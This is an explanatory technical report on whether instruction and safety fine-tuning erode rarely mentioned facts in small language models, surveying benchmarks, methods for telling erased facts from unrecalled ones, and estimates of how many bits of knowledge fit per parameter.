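# Whether fine-tuning for behavior erodes rare factual knowledge in small models

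## How small models store facts and are trained to behave

Language models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which they process a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, but it changes the same stored numbers that hold the facts, so the model may lose some of what it learned, especially facts that only a few documents mention. The concern is greatest for small models, which have the least room to store information.

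Few documents mention Lake Vygozero in northwestern Russia, which covers about 1,250 square kilometres. Khalil and Mourad (2026) used it as their example in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, which compared how well base and tuned versions of a model recall the areas of 100 places. A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet tuned, has learned only to continue text, so they used unfinished sentences as prompts, such as "The total area of Vygozero is". The base version of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion parameters, gave the right area for 88 places. The tuned version did so for 58, so it failed on at least 30 places that the base version got right. An answer counted as right if it was within 5 percent of the reference figure, under the rules of a contest the researchers had entered at AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases. They scored each version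 on whichever wording suited it best, so both figures are probably a little high.

Tuning may have erased those 30 areas, or they may still be in the model but no longer come out in answer to an ordinary prompt. The tuned model may also have learned to decline questions of this sort. The title of Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* illustrates the difference between a missing fact and an unreachable one, which matters because a better prompt can recover only the unreachable one. Results from Gemma 3 27B may not apply to small models, which this report defines as having up to about 10 billion parameters, because it has nearly three times that many.

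### Parameters, probabilities and stored facts

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn text into a prediction. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During pretraining, the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the document. The loss at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

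A model stores the area of Vygozero only in the sense that its parameters make the tokens of "1,250" probable after words about that area. To answer, the software either picks the most probable token each time or draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. With random drawing, a weakly stored fact can appear in only one reply out of ten. Each weight affects many predictions, so a training step on one text also shifts the probabilities of tokens in other texts.

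### Why frequency governs what a model learns

Every document that states a fact pushes the parameters a little toward it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, that the expected push toward a fact is proportional to the share of the training text that states it. For a rare fact these pushes are infrequent, and training on other text in between tends to overwrite them. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment that shows this directly. Researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining text and tracked their probabilities, which rose in many small steps and decayed again unless the fact reappeared. A model can also reduce its loss on rare facts by guessing plausibly, which is easier than storing them. For example, a model that has learned roughly how large Russian lakes tend to be will do tolerably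 well on most of them without storing the area of any.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on the number of relevant pretraining documents. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. Human annotators given the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped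 significantly on questions that had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had already failed most of them. This strongly suggests that the relationship is causal, although the counts overstate how often the facts appear. In a hand check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so 10 "relevant" documents may amount to three actual statements of the fact.

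Very small models are much more accurate on facts that appear often in their training data. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both halves of each fact. The models were right 26 to 33 percent of the time on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89 percent of the time on more frequent ones. They only had to rank a list of possible answers, so even the lower range overstates how well they know the facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a test on models of 360 million parameters using invented facts, which allow an exact count of exposures. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000, which puts a fact that appears in only a handful of documents at the very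 bottom of the curve.

During pretraining, a model can learn some rare facts and forget some common ones. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it learned about 8 percent of the facts that appeared one to ten times and lost about 5 percent of those that appeared more than a thousand times. Forgetting is thus an ordinary part of pretraining, before any fine-tuning. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that when researchers continue training a finished model on new documents, the best predictor of whether it acquires or keeps an updated fact is how often the subject appeared in the original text. Gains on facts about rarely mentioned subjects were small and soon vanished.

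### From base model to tuned model

A base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions in the same style. Tuning trains the model to behave as people expect an assistant to.

The usual sequence begins with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, though developers usually compute it only on the tokens of the answer. They also wrap each exchange in a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Base models vary in how well they handle these templates. In the experiments in *Base LLMs refuse too*, the base version of one small Qwen model worked with the chat version's template without trouble, while the base version of Gemma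 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. Comparing a base model fairly with its tuned version therefore requires some care with the prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) often comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the loss includes a reference to the starting model that discourages large departures from it. Developers who want stronger mathematics or programming add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks which are right, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model learns from its own output and the checker's results, without any new documents.

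Safety training uses the same methods on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually also on harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with normal answers. Many developers mix these examples into instruction tuning and DPO instead of running a separate stage. The effect on rare facts is hard to predict. Badhe and colleagues describe one way it could be harmful, in which a model that loses reward for wrong or unsafe answers learns to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for any loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as its developers want.

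Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design into one model of the same size, usually by some form of averaging and without further training. Most work on merging combines several specialized tuned models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) instead merges base models with their tuned versions to undo part of the alignment tax, which in that case is damage to how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Merging a tuned model with its base might also restore facts lost in tuning.

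A released model has typically been through several of these stages, and its maker seldom publishes the intermediate versions. Comparing only the base and released models therefore cannot establish which stage caused a gap between them, such as Gemma's 88 against 58.

None of the stages adds parameters. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has the same number after tuning as before. Some developers train a small set of extra weights with a method called LoRA, but they can merge these into the existing weights afterwards, which returns the model to its original size. What a model learns about behavior therefore goes into weights that already store its facts. Whether this must erode the facts depends partly on how many bits each parameter can hold and how many are already in use.

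### Testing recall without documents

Researchers use closed-book tests to find out what a model has stored. The model gets a question or an unfinished sentence and must answer without a search engine or documents. The tests differ mainly in how rare their facts are and in whether the model has to produce the answer or choose it from several options.

PopQA is the most useful benchmark for rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced it, with about 14,000 questions generated from the public database Wikidata using templates for 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The dataset records the monthly page views of each subject's Wikipedia article as a measure of popularity, so researchers can look at obscure subjects separately. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored about 15 percent,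 and GPT-3, then among the largest models, scored 19 percent. Increasing model size had improved scores almost entirely on popular subjects.

Some PopQA answers are easy to guess. A person's country can often be guessed from their name, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a color, so part of that 15 percent is probably not recall. Page views are also only a proxy for frequency in the training text. When Gottesman and colleagues compared several indicators, the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views did.

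TriviaQA is an older and easier test. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) presented 95,000 questions and answers from quiz websites, with supporting documents, as a test of reading. Researchers now commonly leave the documents out, so the model must answer from memory. Quiz writers favor facts that people might know, and Kandpal and colleagues found that most of the questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the pretraining data. A model could therefore lose many of its rare facts and keep its TriviaQA score.

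SimpleQA, introduced by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, is at the other extreme. People wrote its 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and a second person had to reach the writer's answer independently. Answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which is useful here because tuning can change how often a model declines to answer as well as how often it is right. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, answered 5 percent of the questions correctly and left 75 percent unattempted. GPT-4o-mini answered 9 percent correctly and attempted nearly all of them.

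In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and some wrong reference answers, and they cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions. Both versions select questions by difficulty, and neither records how often a fact occurs in training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a newer closed-book test that requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so each fact probably appeared in the model's pretraining data. A bigger problem for small models is that their scores on such hard tests start near zero and have little room to fall.

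Many papers on tuning report none of these and rely on MMLU, a set of exam and textbook questions in 57 subjects introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). MMLU is weak evidence about rare facts, and a model's score can stay steady after tuning despite a sizeable loss of them. Commonly taught material appears in many documents, and a fair number of the questions test calculation or legal reasoning more than recall. Each question has four options, and the usual scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Partial knowledge may be enough to put the right letter ahead even when the model could never have written the answer unaided. Guessing also hides losses. If a model recalls a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so losing the answers to 10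 percent of the questions lowers the score by only 7.5 points. Tuning often makes a model better at the multiple-choice format itself, which can offset the rest of the drop.

### Why small models

A 175-billion-parameter model takes up more than 300 gigabytes of memory and needs several data-center processors, whereas a model with a few billion parameters runs on a laptop or phone (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2026, *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*). People run small models for privacy, to save money, or because they have no internet connection, and a model that works offline often can't look facts up. Even when it can search, a small model makes poorer use of the passages it finds and sometimes answers wrongly when a passage contains the right answer.

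Small models are improving fast on most benchmarks. Alkiek and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. The number of facts a model can store has not kept pace, because it depends on the number of parameters. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, two base models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, scored 13.9 and 14.9 percent on PopQA. On the questions whose subject and answer often appear together in text, they scored 74 and 73 percent. The models are weak almost only on rare facts, and they know few of them. If a model that starts at 14 percent drops three points, it loses about a fifth of its correct answers.

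## Telling a lost fact from one the model fails to say

When a tuned model fails to give the area of Lake Vygozero, tuning may have erased the figure, left it stored but not recallable with an ordinary question, or taught the model to decline to answer. Or the model may never have learned the figure in pretraining, so tuning did not remove it. A grader may also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as a full sentence where the scoring program expects a bare number.

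An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it fails to say. Telling them apart requires testing the model before and after fine-tuning, with at least two kinds of prompt. One is an ordinary question, and the other is a passage like the one from which the model originally learned the fact, cut off just before the answer.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Base model, given the passage | Tuned model, given the passage | Tuned model, asked an ordinary question |
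|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Erased by tuning | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Encoded but not recalled | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Declined or rejected by the grader | Right | Right, if it attempts an answer | No answer, or a right answer in the wrong form |

The tuned model's answers look the same whether pretraining never encoded a fact or tuning erased it, so the tester has to check the base model to distinguish the two. The passage shows whether the tuned model still encodes a fact that it cannot recall. For a rejected answer, reading what the model wrote is enough. If the model declines, it has given no evidence either way, so the tester first has to obtain an answer, for instance by asking for a best guess or having the model finish a sentence.

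### Encoding and recall

Google Research built a benchmark called WikiProfile to measure encoding and recall separately. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers give the model the article's text that precedes Paterson's name and have the model continue it. Tuned models often continue a passage plausibly without stating the fact, so a second version of the test replaces only the last, unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name.

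The knowledge tests leave out the passage. Two questions ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson helped to form. The other four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. The grade for a question is *c*/(*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, and it knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four open questions. The standard for encoding is looser because passing one test is enough to show that the fact is stored, whereas usable knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of the question.

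The researchers tested 13 models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Results for the four Gemma 3 models were very different, as these percentages of facts show:

| Gemma 3 model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only after reasoning | Recalled directly |
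|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |

When the 27B model fails to recall a fact directly, the most common reason is that the fact is encoded in its weights but the model can't retrieve it. This explains few of the 1B model's failures. A better prompt could recover at most 14 percent of the facts from the 1B model, because it shows no sign of encoding the rest. The 4B model falls in between, with more facts missing than encoded but irretrievable.

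Google Research concludes that scaling up a model improves encoding but does not necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma 3 family, however, larger models directly recall a larger share of the facts they encode, rising from about 6 percent at 1B to 24 percent at 4B and 47 percent at 27B. The 1B model therefore encodes the fewest facts and recalls the smallest share of them.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 99.5 percent of popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63 percent of the rare ones and 85 percent of the popular ones. The gap in recall was also much larger than the gap in encoding for most of the other models tested, with 10 of the 13 models showing this pattern. The exceptions were Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B. In small models, then, failure to store rare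 facts is at least as much of a problem as failure to recall them.

The study did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so the 85 percent of facts that Gemma 3 1B fails to encode could include some that its pretraining stored and its tuning erased. The researchers also chose fairly prominent facts so that even small models would encode some.

The grading adds some uncertainty, mostly for small models. Graders could mark an answer as partly right, meaning correct at a different level of detail, or as unattempted. The researchers excluded these answers and dropped a fact if no usable answers remained for a whole pair of questions. This removed about 1 percent of the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 10 percent for Gemma 3 1B. If partly right answers count as right, the share of facts that Gemma 3 1B encodes rises from 14 to 22 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's share hardly changes.

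### Signs that a missing fact survives

Besides completing a passage, a model can reveal a fact it cannot recall by recognizing the answer. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and 74 percent when it ran in reverse. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models had evidently stored the link between the two names, although they could not always produce the name in reverse.

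Asking a model to reason first can also recover a fact that it encodes but cannot recall directly. In models trained to reason, this recovered 40 to 65 percent of such facts. The test is less dependable for the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training. Prompting them to reason mainly made their answers more varied, so they hit on the right answer more often but gave it less consistently.

A model can retain some information about a fact even when it never gives the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. They drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a proposed answer is right from the numbers a model computes while processing the question and that answer.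 For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to these lists, the probe scored it above every wrong answer in 9 percent of all questions.

Recognizing a supplied answer is easier than producing it, so a better prompt would not necessarily elicit these facts. But the result does show that an answer can be missing from a large sample of the model's outputs and still be stored in its weights.

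A probe trained only on a base model can overstate how much information the model loses during tuning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They tested pairings stated in the prompt, not facts stored in pretraining. The accuracy of a probe trained once, on the base model, fell from 86 to 71 percent. When they retrained the probe at each step, accuracy fell only to 79 percent, which removed about half of the apparent loss. They also point out that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

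Recovery is stronger evidence, because the model itself produces the answer. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model that gets worse at an old task after training on a new one has often kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to apply it to that task. In their experiments with synthetic data, the first few training steps on the new task were enough to cause this loss.

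In the 2026 study *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, researchers fine-tuned a model on new facts alone. Recall of the old facts collapsed, then returned as training continued on the same new facts. The model never saw the old facts again, so they must have survived the collapse. Anyone who measured accuracy only at the low point would have concluded that training had erased them. A slower, lasting decline followed the recovery, so the same run also included real forgetting.

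*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained facts into a model over twenty updates, then looked at earlier facts on which the model now failed every question. Of its 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. This suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones, though a model that had lost the older facts might make the same mistakes.

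If a model recalls a fact again without being retrained on it, the fact was still stored. Failure to recall it doesn't prove the fact was lost, because a different prompt might bring it back.

### Counting losses fact by fact

Average accuracy can hide losses, because a tuned model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same score as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. Its measure of forgetting, *F*, is the share of questions that the model got right before and wrong after. It counts changes from wrong to right separately.

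On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are due to luck. A model may guess right the first time and wrong the second without having lost any knowledge. To correct for this, the researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the *m* options. On average, it then makes *m* − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy *a* gets a share (1 − *a*)/(*m* − 1) of all questions right by luck.

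A false loss requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it. Treating the two as independent gives the expected share of false losses:

(1 − *a*_before)/(*m* − 1) × (1 − *a*_after)

Subtracting this from *F* gives chance-adjusted forgetting, with any negative result set to zero.

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent and no question goes from wrong to right, *F* is 0.10. The correction is (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02, so adjusted forgetting is 0.08. Harmon and colleagues give an example with the same fall in accuracy but put adjusted forgetting at about 6 percent, which does not follow from their formula.

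The condition that no question goes from wrong to right makes a large difference. If the model guesses again on the questions it does not know, about a quarter of its original wrong answers should turn right, which is 5 percent of all questions. Accuracy then falls to 70 percent only if 15 percent of the questions go from right to wrong, which makes adjusted forgetting 0.13. The calculation therefore requires the answers to individual questions, not just the two averages.

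The researchers also calculate the most a model could forget, which is the share of answers it knew beforehand rather than guessed. For questions with *m* options and a starting accuracy of *a*, this share is (*m* × *a* − 1)/(*m* − 1). On four-option questions, it is 73 percent for a model that scores 80 percent, but only 20 percent for one that scores 40 percent.

Neither assumption behind the correction is quite realistic, because partial knowledge makes guesses better than chance and a model may favor the same wrong option every time. The researchers acknowledge that the measure also cannot separate erased facts from answers lost in other ways. When they read individual answers, they found that some models trained on programming put their answer inside Python code or gave a number where the test required an option's letter, and a scoring program can count either as a forgotten fact.

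### Why both versions need the same prompt

A model's answer depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so if a tester changes both at once, the cause of a difference is unclear. Harmon and colleagues gave their base models a few worked examples to teach them the answer format, and used chat templates for tuned models where available. That is a sensible way to get good answers from each, but some of the difference they measured may come from the prompts.

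Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's score. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which six models answered the same questions under two instructions, with no supporting facts supplied. One instruction restricted the models to the supplied facts, and the other let them use what they had learned in training. The average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness, was 0.299 under the permissive instruction and almost nine-tenths lower, at 0.035, under the strict one, although the weights were identical. The test is artificial, since a working system would supply the facts, but it shows how easily the effect of an instruction can be mistaken for forgetting.

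To control for the prompt, Khalil and Mourad gave the base and tuned versions of each model the same unfinished sentences, and also questioned the tuned version in its chat format. The base version of Gemma 3 12B gave the right area for 72 of 100 places. The tuned version got 32 right with the unfinished sentences and 37 in chat. For Mistral Nemo, the base version got 71 right, and the tuned version got 66 with the unfinished sentences and 63 in chat. Switching to chat therefore does not explain the gap in either model.

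A shared prompt can put the base model at a disadvantage if it uses chat markers or complete requests, which tuned models are trained on and some base models handle badly. The safest approach is to compare the two versions twice, first with a shared prompt and then with the format that suits each version best. A loss that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come from the prompt alone.

### Why a lower sampling ceiling does not prove erasure

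Khalil and Mourad also measured the sampling ceiling, the share of questions for which the right answer appears at least once in repeated samples. They drew 8 to 12 samples per wording. Tuning lowered the ceiling from 95 to 69 percent in Gemma 3 27B and from 84 to 47 percent in Gemma 3 12B. It fell much less in two other models, from 82 to 77 percent in Gemma 2 27B and from 90 to 87 percent in Mistral Nemo. Khalil and Mourad took the large drop in Gemma 3 27B as a sign that the tuned model had forgotten facts.

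A drop in the ceiling can also mean that the right answer has become less probable. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten samples, this is 89 percent when *p* is 0.2 and 18 percent when *p* is 0.02. Ten samples will therefore usually miss a fact whose probability has fallen to 0.02, even though the model still gives it about once in every 50 attempts. With a hundred samples, the chance of seeing it rises to 87 percent.

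Tuning often makes a model's answers less varied, which can lower the probability of every answer except the most likely one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also released its intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two tuned versions kept 34 and 38 percent of the base model's variety. The version tuned for reasoning lost most of that variety in supervised fine-tuning, while the general assistant version also lost much of it in DPO. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average.

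The same narrowing appears at other sizes. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups, compared with 3.6 for the tuned version. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that the base version of a 3-billion-parameter model gave varied answers, while the tuned version gave nearly uniform ones. That base version's answers were also much worse, so variety alone does not indicate knowledge. These studies did not test rare facts, but their results make narrowing a serious alternative explanation to erasure.

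*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines tasks such as imitating the spread of answers to an opinion survey. Tuned models could describe the spread but, when sampled repeatedly, gave nearly the same answer each time. In extreme cases, the gap between the two most probable answers exceeded 14 natural-log units, making the second less than a millionth as probable as the first, so no practical number of samples would reveal it. The models still had the information, and a differently worded request brought it out.

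Narrowing the range of answers a model gives does not keep it from finding the right one in repeated attempts when that answer is already its most likely one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that every version of Olmo 3 solved 94 to 97 percent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base version was right on 56 percent of single attempts and the reasoning version on 93 percent, so much of the lost variety was mistakes. The risk is greater for a weakly stored fact, because the right answer may be only one of several candidates and not the most likely.

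But narrowing alone cannot explain Khalil and Mourad's results, because it would make a model's most frequent answer more frequent without changing which answer that is. The scores of 88 and 58 for Gemma 3 27B count only each version's most frequent answer, so tuning must have changed that answer for many places. It may have erased the correct areas or only made them less likely than other figures, and the samples are not enough to tell which.

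### What a fair comparison requires

A test of erasure should begin with facts that the base model has been shown to encode, since tuning cannot erase anything else. The base and tuned models should receive the same passages, questions and worked examples, with the same sampling settings, and the tuned model should also get its usual chat format. The tester should compare results fact by fact, adjust multiple-choice scores for guessing, and count declined or badly formatted answers separately. Running the base model twice would show how many answers change by chance.

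With an open model, the tester can also calculate the probability of the right answer directly instead of relying on samples. If the tuned model fails to produce a fact in any of these conditions, and the right answer is no more probable than a plausible wrong one, the fact is a good candidate for having been lost. The number of such facts is an upper limit on how many were lost, because an untried prompt might bring some of them back.

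## How much factual knowledge fits in a given number of parameters

In Google Research's tests, Gemma 3 27B encoded about three-quarters of the facts and Gemma 3 1B about one in seven. Larger models store more, and several research groups have tried to measure how much more, usually in bits per parameter. Their estimates range from less than one bit to nearly four, depending on what the models had to store and how often it appeared in training.

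### Counting a fact in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. If an institution could date from any year between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 candidates, so identifying the year takes log₂ 500, or about 9, bits. This corresponds to about nine questions that each halve the remaining years, because 2⁹ is 512.

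The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how much of it the model can predict from other information. If the institution's name narrows the year to the twentieth century, 100 candidates remain, and the year takes 6.6 bits. A detail that follows from something the model has already stored should take no additional bits.

The training loss also measures partial knowledge. With logarithms to base 2, the loss −log₂ *p* is the number of bits the model still lacks. A model that assigns equal probability to 512 years lacks 9 bits. If training raises the probability of the right year to one-half, the model lacks 1 bit and has stored the other 8. At a probability of one in eight, it has stored 6 of the 9 bits, but random sampling would produce the right year only once in eight attempts on average.

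### Two bits per parameter in ideal conditions

Nobody knows how many separate facts an ordinary pretraining collection contains, so its bits are hard to count. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by inventing people. A program drew each person's details at random from fixed lists and wrote them up in English sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The lengths of the lists determine how many bits a biography contains:

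| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Learning which names exist adds a little more, about 4 bits per person for 10 million people whose names come from a pool of 160 million.

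The researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on only these biographies, in sets covering 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in different wording. To measure how much a model had stored, they added up its loss on only the tokens that stated the facts. The best models consistently stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When the biographies contained 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned them almost perfectly.

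At 2 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model could hold the details of about 40 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Both figures assume that this ratio holds well beyond the largest model they trained, and the Wikipedia comparison also relies on a rough guess at how many bits its words contain.

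After being fine-tuned on questions about half of the people, a model could answer questions about nearly everything it had memorized about the other half. Only models at their capacity limit did noticeably worse at answering questions than at completing the original sentences.

Conditions in real pretraining are much less favorable. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. In another test, seven-eighths of the training tokens were filler, biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never came up during training. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, this filler cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, the models stored less of it than they had with 100 exposures and no filler.

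The damage came from filler details that appeared too rarely to learn, which are common on the web. Repeated filler about only 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, which suggests that models can learn to favor a source if they can recognize it. A small model may therefore fail to learn a rare fact even when it has room to store it.

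Capacity also depends on how precisely the parameters are stored, and people often compress small models to fit them on a phone or laptop. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the parameters to 8 bits each after training barely reduced capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. They tried only one compression method, and others may preserve more capacity.

### Why other experiments give different figures

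*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate, based on models trained on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. The strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can reduce its loss only by memorizing them.

The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. They calculated how much each model had stored by subtracting the bits it still lacked from the total in the data. The amount stored rose with the number of strings and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most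 of the extra precision did not add storage.

One likely reason for the higher figure is that every token in a random string counts toward the total. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, though their models also had to learn English sentences. When they gave each person a single fixed biography, capacity for facts dropped slightly, which they attributed to the models also memorizing sentence structure.

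Training time is another likely reason. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so a model trained on 36,000 strings processed each one about 57,000 times. Each biography appeared at most 1,000 times. Nobody has trained the same models on both kinds of data for equally long, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

The same general method can give a much lower figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes an experiment in which very small Transformers were trained to assign a random label to each input. The smallest held only about 4,900 bits, and capacity grew by 0.78 bits for each added parameter. A bits-per-parameter figure measured on one task evidently can't be assumed to hold for another.

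Other researchers count whole facts instead of bits. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, trained Transformers on statements generated from Wikidata and measured how many each could store at 80 percent accuracy. A model with 55 million parameters stored 1 million facts, and one with 160 million stored 7 million. Capacity grew linearly with parameter count but not in proportion to it. Roughly tripling the parameters gave seven times as many facts, so the smaller model stored fewer facts per parameter.

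Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, such as founding dates and legal representatives, from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95 percent of them exactly. Capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters outside the vocabulary embeddings. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million of these parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

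Capacity rose with the number of passes through the data and levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models could hardly memorize facts accurately.

Lu and colleagues also trained models on Wikidata facts and estimated that storing all 15 billion would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 passes through the data. Even if the average fact contained 20 bits, the model would store 0.3 bits per parameter, compared with the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li found for the same number of exposures. The 95 percent standard explains some of the gap, since it excludes partial knowledge.

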